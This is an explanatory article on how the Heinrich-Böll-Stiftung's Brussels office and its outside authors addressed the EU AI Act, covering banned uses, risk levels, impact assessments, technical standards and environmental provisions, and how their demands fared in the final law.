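# The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Brussels office and the EU AI Act

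## What is the Brussels office, and how did it work on the AI Act?

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, named after the writer Heinrich Böll, is a Berlin-based political foundation affiliated with Germany's Green party, Alliance 90/The Greens. Its Brussels office deals with the EU institutions, and since 2020 it has published and hosted a modest amount of work on the EU's rules for artificial intelligence. Those rules became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis call it the first legally binding "horizontal" law on AI, meaning that it applies across sectors. Outside authors wrote much of what the office published on the Act, and some of it began in the foundation's other offices.

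### A party foundation

Each of Germany's established parties has a foundation associated with it. The Christian Democrats have the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, and the Social Democrats have the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. The foundations run seminars, give scholarships and keep offices abroad. They are funded mostly by federal grants, which several ministries distribute. Under a 2023 law, the grants depend partly on how consistently the associated party has won seats in the Bundestag. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1986 that the foundations must stay separate from the parties in law and in practice, so the Greens' foundation cannot pay for a Green election campaign.

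The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung fields no candidates, but it doesn't pretend to be neutral. Its *About us* page gives its primary task as "political education and advocacy". There the foundation says it is independent of the party and its parliamentary group, but calls itself "an integral part of the green movement". It is legally a registered association, and according to its *Imprint*, the German tax authorities recognise it as a non-profit that promotes culture, education and development aid.

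The foundation is harder to distinguish from a lobby group. It represents no industry or client, but it describes part of its work as advocacy and appears in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. In March 2025 the Brussels office also joined Climate Action Against Disinformation, a campaigning coalition of more than 50 organisations. The office differs from a research institute, which would have staff researchers who publish their own findings. Its programme heads invite, commission and edit, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung describes it as a "dialogue office".

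### The office and its digital programme

The foundation has 34 offices worldwide. Its Brussels office runs five programmes, one of which, EU Democracy and Digital Policy, covers AI as well as the rule of law, EU-UK relations and the Western Balkans. Zora Siebert has headed that programme since January 2019 and also co-leads the foundation's Digital Policy Cluster. She previously worked for a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) on data protection, IT security and artificial intelligence, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Zora Siebert* profile, so she had experience inside the Parliament before the Commission proposed anything on AI. During her parental leave, the office's director, Roderick Kefferpütz, took over questions about the programme.

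Most of the office's digital work concerns online platforms. Frequent subjects are climate disinformation and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. On climate disinformation, the office has run a fellowship for journalists, supported an information hub built by the research group EU DisinfoLab, and published a factsheet comparing the platforms' policies. AI gets less attention. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists 35 articles, against 102 on its *Technology and Digitalisation* page, and the two lists overlap. None of the four longer publications listed under AI is about the AI Act. They deal with autonomous weapons (2018), AI and the climate (2020), platforms and climate misinformation (2025) and the ownership of digital spaces (2026).

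The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's shorter pieces also cover many subjects besides the Act. In mid-April 2024, a month after Parliament adopted the Act, a list of ten recent items from the foundation included one commentary on it, one analysis comparing it with US policy, and an essay on human love in the age of AI.

The office publishes article-length commentaries and analyses, often by academics or campaigners. Siebert conducts interviews herself, some of them in a short series called "3 Questions". Outside specialists write longer policy papers. In October 2022 the office published on its site a set by Jim Killock, who runs the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. One of these papers covers the draft AI Act and technical standards. The office also hosts panels, posts the recordings, and produces a podcast. Some texts have appeared elsewhere first, such as "AI wants our water",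 a commentary by Friederike Rohde and Paz Peña that ran in Project Syndicate on 6 November 2025 and on the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung site four days later.

This makes it hard to say what the office itself thinks. According to its imprint, articles marked as the work of external contributors "do not reflect the opinions of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung". The office's choice of whom to publish is some evidence of its interests, but an outside author's demand for a ban or a new duty isn't a position of the office unless its own staff adopt it. Pieces by staff in other offices need similar care. The Washington office, which supplied several of the analyses on AI, is an independent non-profit under US law, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Who we are* page.

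### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act started as a discussion paper, the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission presented on 19 February 2020. Wahl (2020) summarised it in *Commission*, for the legal journal eucrim. High-risk uses of AI, in fields such as health, policing, justice and transport, were to be transparent, traceable and subject to human oversight. For lower-risk uses, the Commission suggested only a voluntary label. It also wanted a public debate on remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance by their faces or bodies) and on what could justify exceptions to a general prohibition.

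In April 2021 the Commission proposed the regulation. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Progressive Post's *AI act* page. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated in private, in talks known as a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through a package called the Digital Omnibus.

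The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and the duties depend on the level:

| Risk level | What the Act requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban, under Article 5 | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people |
| High | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale | Software that filters job applications |
| Limited | Disclosure | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
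| Minimal | Almost nothing new | A spam filter |

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because a model that can be used in thousands of products doesn't fit into one risk level. Ruschemeier and Bareis trace many of the Act's weaknesses to its attempt to protect fundamental rights with the tools of product-safety law while also building a competitive European market for AI. Both guests in the office's first interview on the subject approached it from a fundamental-rights perspective.

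### What the office did in 2020

No publication or event of the Brussels office devoted to the White Paper is known. The office's record on the planned AI law begins with a conversation that Siebert held on 29 May 2020, published on 22 June as the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The EU's Digital Policy* (2020). The Commission's consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission sets out data strategy AI white paper* page, so it was open during the conversation but had closed by the time the office published it. AI was the last of three topics, after the pandemic and the Digital Services Act, and none of the three speakers mentioned the White Paper by name.

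Siebert's guests were Alexandra Geese, a German MEP in the Greens/EFA group, and Diego Naranjo, head of policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations. Naranjo wanted AI rules to be "human-centric and not innovation-centric". He asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, which was one of EDRi's main campaigns that year. He also wanted democratic oversight and evidence of need before public authorities used AI at all, and was worried about its use in predictive policing and criminal sentencing. He welcomed new law on algorithmic transparency but did not want to reopen the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

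Geese had a more direct stake, since she was drafting her committee's report on AI. This was a non-binding "own-initiative" report, which Parliament can write before the Commission proposes a law. She said the draft contained clear obligations to combat bias and that, to her surprise, all the political groups seemed to accept them. Her main objection to the Commission's approach was that a split between low and high risk was "not nuanced enough". She preferred the model of the German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that had advised the German government to use several risk levels.

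As she described it, some uses of AI would be banned and others would need an assessment before they could start. She placed systems whose risk nobody yet knew between these two groups. Companies could deploy these systems, but ordinary people who suspected harm could ask a national authority to examine the documentation or test the tool.

The final Act is closer to this than to the White Paper. It has several levels, a list of bans, and assessments before sale for high-risk systems. It goes only part of the way on redress. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and have the authority organise a test of it, but the individual citizens Geese had in mind cannot. The Act also has no real counterpart to her middle group, uncertain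 systems that would be allowed to run and be checked on complaint. Its "limited risk" level instead requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or that a machine made what they see.

Geese credited the idea of several levels to the German commission and was already writing it into a parliamentary report, so it would be a mistake to attribute the resemblance to the office. The interview gave readers an early and fairly clear account of an argument that was going on anyway.

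The office used the conversation format again in December 2020, when it published the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Green Ideas for the Future of Europe* (2020), a volume timed to Germany's presidency of the EU Council. It collects 20 conversations between Green politicians and people from civil society. Contributors include the MEPs Ska Keller, Bas Eickhout and Geese. The foreword, by Siebert and the office's then director Eva van de Rakt, has a paragraph on digital policy that covers disinformation, the Digital Services Act, the stalled ePrivacy Regulation and access to encrypted messages. The paragraph doesn't mention AI, which suggests the subject was a low priority for the office four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

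In the same month, the office released its first substantial publication on AI in civilian life. *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (Kaack, Donti and colleagues, 2020) describes how machine learning could help climate policy, for instance by forecasting solar power or tracking deforestation, and how it could do harm, for instance by speeding up oil and gas exploration. Machine-learning and policy researchers at universities in North America and Europe wrote the paper, including three chairs of the volunteer group Climate Change AI. Siebert signed the foreword with colleagues from Berlin and Washington and moderated the online launch on 3 December. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's announcement, *How Artificial Intelligence could help mitigate climate change* (2020), lists the launch as a Brussels event. The paper's recommendations address policymakers in general rather than the Commission's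 plan, but one was relevant to the coming law, namely that governments should "where applicable" require reporting of AI's energy use or emissions.

### Contact with lawmakers

The office's ties to Green MEPs are easy to document, and Geese appears most often. After the 2020 interview, she spoke to the office about the Commission's Democracy Shield, its initiative against disinformation and foreign interference. In April 2026 she discussed AI and European regulation with the journalist Karen Hao at an event that Kefferpütz moderated and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung recorded. The Association of Pacific Rim Universities, a partner that ran a webinar series on AI regulation with the foundation in 2022, reports wider contacts. Its courtesy note, *The Heinrich Böll Stiftung (hbs)*, describes the foundation as "networked" with members of parliament, policy-makers and experts involved in the EU's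 AI law, but does not name any of them.

There is little firm evidence that the foundation met anyone about the AI Act. Its entry in the Transparency Register (number 60404068097-81) shows that it declares an interest in EU policy, but not that any such meeting took place. *Daniel Freund*, a web profile of the Green MEP, lists a meeting with the foundation on 21 April 2026, but the subject was the Hungarian elections. The lack of records for the years most relevant to the Act proves little either way. Until November 2023, Parliament required only committee chairs and the members steering a file to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so other MEPs could have discussed the draft Act with the foundation without disclosing it.

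Some of the programme's work on the Act was aimed at the public. Siebert explained the Act on *Digital Autonomy*, a Data for All podcast whose makers promised to tell citizens what the Digital Services Act and the AI Act meant for them. This is ordinary political education, which a foundation funded by public grants would be expected to do.

No known source credits the office with a change to the text of the Act. That includes the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *In the media* page, the office's own list of its press coverage and citations, where such a success would presumably appear. For 2025, the page has three entries for Siebert's programme and ten for climate, agriculture and trade. Two of the three are academic articles on the AI Act, both published more than a year after the Council adopted it. One, in the Nordic Journal of European Law, is about the Act's missing climate dimension, and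 the other, in Digital Society, is about how its bans came about. The office's publications also appear regularly in the Council's Think Tank Review, a digest of policy papers, so Council officials had a chance to see them.

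## What did it publish on risk levels, banned uses and fundamental rights?

On 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Brussels office published on its website *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, an interview with Sarah Chander by the journalist Angela Chen. Chander led work on AI at EDRi, the digital-rights network whose head of policy had spoken to Siebert the year before. The title came from her main complaint, that the draft served businesses before the people on whom they would use AI.

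The Brussels office published the interview, but it isn't clear which office commissioned it. The Brussels listing and the Washington office's page, *Digitalization*, give the same date, and neither credits an office. The Green European Journal republished the text on 20 May as Chen and Chander's *Automating Bias?* (2021), crediting the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung as a whole and linking to the Brussels site. Chen had written mostly for American publications, and the original has American spelling, which is weak evidence that Washington commissioned it.

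### Chander's case for wider bans

The draft banned the police from using remote biometric identification in public in "real time", for example by running live camera footage through facial recognition software. Chander accepted that this was a ban "in wording" but thought the exceptions far too wide. One covered terrorism, which worried her because European counter-terror policies had a record of singling out Muslims. Another covered serious crimes ranging from rape and murder to "swindling", a term she said she didn't understand. She had criticised the exceptions a week earlier in *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021), an opinion piece for Euronews.

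She called the draft "very commercially minded" for two reasons. Developers of high-risk systems would mostly assess their own compliance, so the people who profited from a system would also decide whether it met the rules. The draft also mainly governed dealings between developers and the companies or public authorities that bought their systems, so a person wrongly profiled by police software would gain no rights of their own. She also objected to the EU's aim of spreading AI through every sector, which she thought would extend private companies' role in public services.

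Chander wanted more bans, starting with predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. She rejected the common belief that developers could remove the bias from such systems, because the systems work in a society already unequal by race and class, and no "technical tweak" to the data would change that. Her argument is strongest for software that learns from arrest records, since arrests partly reflect where the police choose to look. It is less clearly right for software that learns from crimes reported by victims, which she didn't discuss.

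Chander was also alarmed by systems that claim to recognise race, disability or gender identity automatically. The draft did not ban all of these, or even class them all as high-risk. She admitted that she hadn't researched every use on the high-risk list and that safeguards might be enough for some, but she wanted outside checks on those. She also wanted civil society and the people affected to have a say in which uses the EU banned or classed as high-risk, a decision the draft left largely to the Commission.

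### Erler's three cases

The next piece on the subject, *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, was more cautious about bans. Alexandre Erler, a philosopher at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, wrote it in 2021 for the foundation's Hong Kong office, and a notice from his department confirms that it first appeared there. The Brussels office republished it on 3 January 2022, and it is also on the foundation's Seoul site.

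Erler cites the bans as "article 16", "art. 17" and "art. 18", but these are recitals 16 to 18 of the 2021 proposal, which explain the law and create no duties. The bans were in Article 5, while the proposal's actual Articles 16 to 18 set out duties for providers of high-risk systems. The mistake somewhat affects his argument about social scoring. He builds on the recital's reference to scoring "for general purpose", but the ban in Article 5 depended on how the authorities treated someone as a result of the score.

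Erler's first case was manipulation. The draft would have banned AI that distorts people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. He thought this could cover too much. If addiction is a psychological harm and Facebook deliberately makes its product addictive, he asked, would the EU have to ban Facebook? Would it also have to ban Instagram because of its effect on teenagers' body image? In his view, such bans would limit personal freedom too much, although age limits might be easier to defend. He assumed that the Commission was aiming at "dark patterns", the tricks that websites use to get people to do things they didn't intend, and asked for clearer wording.

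Chander criticised the ban on exploiting people's age or disability because it applied only where physical or psychological harm resulted. She said this implied that exploitation without such harm was acceptable.

Erler broadly supported banning the state from social scoring. He conceded that Western accounts often exaggerate China's social credit system, which is fragmented and doesn't give every citizen one overall score. He also took seriously the objection that democracies already score people through credit ratings, staff reviews and penalty points for drivers, but he distinguished these scores because they measure something specific. A general score for being a "good" citizen would let an authoritarian government deduct points for any speech it disliked by calling it "fake news". It would also encourage surveillance, since almost any private behaviour could be relevant. Erler thought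 such a score would be patronising and stigmatising even with safeguards against both dangers, because the state has no business telling citizens that they are good or bad people.

Erler was much less sure about extending the ban to private companies, as some campaigners wanted. His example was Peeple, a Canadian app for rating other people on their personal, professional and romantic lives. He argued that people should presumably be free to use such an app, as long as they do so voluntarily and can refuse without unacceptable consequences. The example doesn't suit the argument very well because, as Erler himself notes, Peeple originally let users rate others without their consent.

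His third case is remote biometric identification. The draft allowed police to use it in real time to find missing children and other victims, to prevent threats to life such as terrorist attacks, and to identify suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Erler saw the appeal of a complete ban, given the risks of wrongful arrest and loss of privacy, but thought an indefinite one would have "significant opportunity costs" for preventing crime. He suggested considering a moratorium while the public debated the conditions for using the technology and engineers worked on its accuracy and bias. He didn't estimate how much crime the technology prevents, so the size of those costs is unclear.

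### The webinars with Asian universities

Erler's article later appeared as related reading on the page for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's three-webinar series *Regulating AI*. The foundation's Hong Kong office organised the series with the Association of Pacific Rim Universities in May and June 2022. The Brussels office had a small role through Siebert, who moderated the first session, on 5 May, about sorting AI by risk.

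Her speakers were Geese, the Green MEP; Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales; and Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of policy management at Keio University in Japan. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Heinrich Böll Stiftung and APRU Discuss Risk-based Governance of AI*, Walsh compared AI to electricity, which is in so many devices that no single rule could regulate it. He thought the Act would set an important precedent, but that much would depend on whether the EU had enough expertise to deal with companies with "vast resources". Geese replied that people should be the ones who "switch the lights on and off". Kokuryo agreed with the EU's risk-based approach but wanted society and technology to evolve together rather than follow a fixed process.

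The second session, on 25 May, covered explainable AI, techniques that let people understand why a system reached a decision. Chander spoke about data rights at the third, on 15 June. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *No Easy Answers on Protection of AI Data Rights* quotes her as arguing that the debate should go beyond personal data to non-discrimination, free expression and social protection. Another speaker, M. Jae Moon of Yonsei University in South Korea, stressed that governments need personal data to make good decisions. He wanted citizens who had agreed to share their data to be able to track its use and withdraw their consent.

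In January, the Hong Kong office and the universities' association published *Regulating AI* (Joffres, 2023), a synthesis of the three discussions. Kal Joffres, who runs the firm Tandemic, had moderated the second session. He does not attribute any statement to a speaker, and he says explicitly that the report does not represent a consensus.

Its most useful example is software that decides who gets a medical appointment first. In Denmark, everyone has the same kind of health insurance and joins the same queue, so the software might be low-risk. In Germany, privately insured patients tend to get appointments sooner than publicly insured ones. Software trained on German records could learn this pattern and move private patients up the queue. It might do so even without data on insurance status, by using other details that correlate with it. Patients in greater medical need would then wait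 longer, and some would die as a result.

Joffres concludes that lawmakers should be careful about "prohibiting entire classes of applications a priori", before anyone knows how and where a system will run. He calls such regulation a "blunt instrument" and would rely more on transparency and continued monitoring. But the example doesn't quite support this conclusion, because nobody was proposing to ban appointment software. It shows that a fixed list of high-risk uses can miss a danger that comes from the surrounding health system. That could equally be an argument for more regulation, at least in Germany.

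Elsewhere the report is closer to Chander's view. Joffres writes that some systems will always produce harmful results because bias is too deeply embedded in their training data, and he gives police data as his example. He also describes COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The software's developer disputed ProPublica's method.

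Chander, Erler and Joffres differ on whether the harm comes from a use of AI itself or from its circumstances. Chander considers predictive policing harmful wherever police are likely to use it, so waiting for evidence from each system makes no sense to her. Erler accepts that reasoning for a state's general scoring of its citizens, but not for facial recognition, which he thinks might be acceptable under the right conditions. Joffres's appointment example supports judging each use in its setting, although his remarks on police data suggest that some uses would fail in any setting.

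### What became law

Article 5 of the final Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It has more bans than the 2021 draft, but nearly all of them have conditions or exceptions. The main demands fared as follows:

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End the police exceptions for real-time biometric identification | Chander | Refused, but with a shorter list of crimes |
| Ban predictive policing | Chander | Partly met |
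| Ban automated recognition of race, disability and gender identity | Chander | Partly met, for race |
| Outside checks on all high-risk systems | Chander | Mostly refused |
| Rights for people affected by AI | Chander | Partly met |
| A say for affected people in what is banned or high-risk | Chander | Mostly refused |
| A clearer ban on manipulation | Erler | Partly met |
| Caution about banning social scoring by private firms | Erler | Refused, but the ban has conditions |
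| Consider a moratorium on remote biometric identification | Erler | Not adopted |
| Caution about banning whole classes of use in advance | Joffres | Partly met, through narrow bans |

The law moved in Chander's direction on "swindling". The draft had used the whole list of 32 offences from the European arrest warrant. The final list, in Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024), has 16, and swindling isn't among them. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when they must request it within 24 hours. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The ban that applies until then is the closest the Act comes to Erler's moratorium,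 but it has no end date and each government can lift it for its own police.

Parliament had gone further in June 2023, when it voted to ban real-time identification in public without exceptions. Chander and her EDRi colleague Ella Jakubowska welcomed its stand against mass surveillance in an article listed on Social Europe's *Sarah Chander* page, although they thought it had left gaps elsewhere. The exceptions returned in the trilogue, and they are hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 5. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) describes Article 5 as covering practices that cannot be used without endangering the EU's fundamental rights and values. The Act classes identification from recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it, with separate rules for the police.

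The Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime, and software that predicts which neighbourhoods will have more crime. Neighbourhood prediction was a large part of what Chander meant by predictive policing, since she was worried about the over-policing of poor and minority communities.

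Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. *Article 5* (2024) omits disability and gender identity from this list and exempts some sorting of biometric data by law enforcement. Systems that infer other protected characteristics are generally high-risk, which is more protection than the draft offered.

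The ban on manipulation became broader in some ways and narrower in another. It now covers deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and applies if distorting someone's behaviour is either the aim or the effect. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, so financial loss can count, but it must be "significant". *The AI Act Chronicles*, from the Slovak AI research institute KInIT, notes that the Act doesn't define the manipulative techniques it bans. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add guidance but aren't binding. The answer to Erler's question about addictive apps therefore still depends on the individual case. The harm condition remains despite Chander's objection, although the ban on exploiting vulnerable people now also protects those in a difficult social or economic situation.

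Against Erler's advice, lawmakers extended the draft's ban on social scoring beyond public authorities. They kept the condition that a score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An app like Peeple could probably operate legally if nobody used its ratings that way. It seems a government could also legally keep a general score of its citizens if it never acted on it, though Erler would have found this objectionable in itself.

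Chander's broader criticism still has some merit. Recital 1 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) lists improving the internal market as the Act's first purpose and mentions protecting fundamental rights later in the same sentence. It also bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them. But this order isn't conclusive. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it often has to justify such laws by the needs of the market.

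Developers still check most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses themselves, under the procedures reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Commission can still amend that list, and civil society has only an advisory role. But the Act gives people some rights that the draft lacked. They can complain, and anyone seriously affected by a decision that relies on most kinds of listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Organisations must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

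The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, added two more bans, on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The foundation did not call for either ban in its material from 2021 and 2022. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the original bans took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under them.

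### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 is the Act's most direct answer to the complaint that it ignored the people affected. It requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, a duty that was not in the Commission's 2021 draft. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are exempt.

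The organisation must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It must also set out how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Joffres had wanted impact assessments to cover everyone a system affects, as well as its users and the owners of the data, and the final text matches his position on this.

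Article 27 requires less than Chander asked for. The organisation assesses itself, and most private employers are exempt even if they use high-risk software to choose staff. The article doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. Recital 96 suggests involving their representatives and civil society where appropriate, but recitals aren't binding. The duty has not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date the compliance site agentliability-eu had given while the change was still pending.

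The assessment would be well suited to identifying that German appointment software favours private patients, because it covers who will use the system, on whom and with what risks. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but it doesn't clearly include software that sets the order of routine appointments. It also makes no distinction between Denmark and Germany. A German clinic could therefore install the software without having to carry out the assessment.

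## What did it publish on technical standards, general-purpose AI and the environment?

A company that develops a high-risk AI system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, usually with the help of technical standards. Jim Killock's October 2022 paper on these standards is part of the dossier *Digital rights post-Brexit*, whose stated purpose is to help policymakers in Britain and the EU discuss the effects of diverging rules. The paper therefore focuses mainly on Britain, and only one of its two case studies is about AI, while the other is about data protection.

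### How a high-risk system reaches the market

Under the final Act, a company that wants to sell software for filtering job applications has to go through these steps:

1. It checks whether the system is high-risk. Recruitment software is on the Act's list.
2. It builds and documents the system to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Act states these in general terms. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail that engineers can test against.
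3. It carries out a conformity assessment. For recruitment software, this means checking its own documentation and quality management against the requirements.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and adds a CE mark, the mark found on toys and machinery. For software, the mark can be digital.
5. It can then sell the system throughout the EU, although national authorities can still investigate it and order it off the market.

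Companies have a strong reason to use the standards. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system following a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with laws that set only "essential requirements" and standards that fill in the technical details.

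### Who writes the standards?

The Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, for technical standards under the AI Act. Killock argued that as private bodies write more of the standards that shape what companies can do, it becomes harder to ensure public accountability and fair representation for the people subject to those standards.

He made this point in a couple of sentences and gave no example, but recruitment software is one. The Act requires the risks remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", so somebody has to decide how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. If a standards committee makes that political decision, no elected politician votes on it.

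Killock wrote more about what Britain had lost. An amendment to the EU's Standardisation Regulation would take away the British Standards Institution's vote on the AI standards. The institution isn't a public body, but small British firms relied on it for a say in international standards. Those that wanted to sell high-risk AI in the EU would still have to follow the standards, and Killock expected the EU's rules to become the global norm. He suggested that Britain might seek mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's product assessments. He thought this would be easier if the International Organization for Standardization adopted the EU standard.

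The amendment passed in December 2022, so he was right about the vote, although the institution remained a member of CEN and CENELEC and British experts could still help with drafting. He also expected the British government to stop accepting CE marks in 2023, as it had planned, but it dropped the plan for most goods.

The case for relying on standards is reasonable. Technology changes faster than the EU can amend a regulation, and a small company may struggle to work out for itself what "human oversight" means in practice. Common standards also stop 27 countries from each interpreting the rules differently, and Killock acknowledged that avoiding fragmentation was one of the draft's aims. In February 2022, the Brussels site republished a more favourable view, a German newspaper group's interview with Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the summary on the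 Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's list of AI articles, he calls standards and oversight "key" to making AI safe for humans.

The final Act includes some protection against the problem Killock described. Before it requests standards, the Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes civil society, though being consulted is much weaker than having a vote. If the standards arrive late or do too little for fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

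### Is it really self-certification?

Killock wrote that high-risk systems would need "self-certification to a technical standard that has yet to be prepared". This is roughly right for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, though the standards are voluntary. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device instead goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves an outside body. Killock also wrote that no member state could regulate a system further once it had its CE mark, but this overlooks national authorities' power to withdraw the system.

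Biometric systems are an exception. Their developers need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Once suitable standards exist, a company selling facial recognition software to shops could follow them and assess its own product. This makes Killock's question about who writes the standards more important than his paper suggests.

The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, attributes this early timing to haste. The request covered ten topics, and in 2024 the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, reported that work was going more slowly than the participants had expected. They often found it hard to agree even on what a new standard should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special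 measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, partly because the standards were missing, and as of early December 2026 the set still appears to be incomplete.

### The environment in three versions of the Act

The Act also relies on standards to limit AI's use of energy and other resources, a subject the Brussels site has covered several times. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, a Brazilian researcher, wrote most of the pieces that deal with the Act. The first, *Underscored by the algorithm* (2022), written with Thiago Guimarães Moraes, also covers low-paid work such as labelling data. They complained that the draft Act left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes, with "no clues" about how to address it. A European Parliament committee had suggested considering environmental impact when deciding which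 systems were high-risk, but they thought the suggestion lacked detail.

Their best-known figure was that developing a single language model had emitted about 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The figure in the original study was about 626,000 pounds, for an unusually energy-intensive automated search for a model's design. Ordinary training emitted far less.

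Laranjeira de Pereira returned to the subject in *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* (2024), which the Brussels office published on 8 April 2024, less than a month after Parliament adopted the Act. He described a law that had improved in Parliament and then lost most of the improvements in the trilogue:

| Text | Provision | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Article 69 | Voluntary codes of conduct could cover sustainability |
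| Parliament's position, 2023 | Article 4a | Everyone should develop and use AI in an environmentally friendly way |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record their energy use and allow measurement of their resource use |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Article 28b | Developers of foundation models must reduce energy and resource use and make it measurable |
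| Parliament's position, 2023 | Article 29a | Organisations using high-risk systems must assess foreseeable harm to the environment |
| Final Act, 2024 | Article 40 | The Commission must request standards on resource use |
| Final Act, 2024 | Article 95 | Voluntary codes of conduct can cover the environment |
| Final Act, 2024 | Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose AI models must document energy use |

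Parliament used the term "foundation models" for large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. The final Act's term, "general-purpose AI models", covers largely the same models.

His article numbers are correct except for one. He cites the final rule on codes of conduct as Article 69, its number in the 2021 proposal, but it is Article 95 in the published law. He probably worked partly from an earlier text. His quotation from Article 40 includes the phrase "other resources consumption", which appears in the pre-publication version on Algolia's AI Act site but not in the law.

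### His objections to the final text

Laranjeira de Pereira accepted that Article 40 could reduce AI's demand for resources if the EU implemented it well, but he doubted that it would. Standards take a long time to write, and many members of standards bodies come from companies, which have little reason to favour greener methods that cost more. He also found the wording too vague. It names only energy and groups everything else under "other resources", so whether the standards covered water and minerals would depend on how specific the Commission chose to be. Even a very good standard might achieve little, because companies can ignore it, and those that follow it assess themselves and needn't publish the results.

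His case is stronger than he made it. Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of compliance only with requirements that the Act contains, and the Act doesn't require high-risk systems to save energy. A company would therefore gain no legal advantage from following an environmental standard, although he assumed it would gain that presumption. The published text, in *Art. 40 AI Act*, provides only for "reporting and documentation processes" to improve resource performance, and energy use was not among the ten topics in the Commission's May 2023 request.

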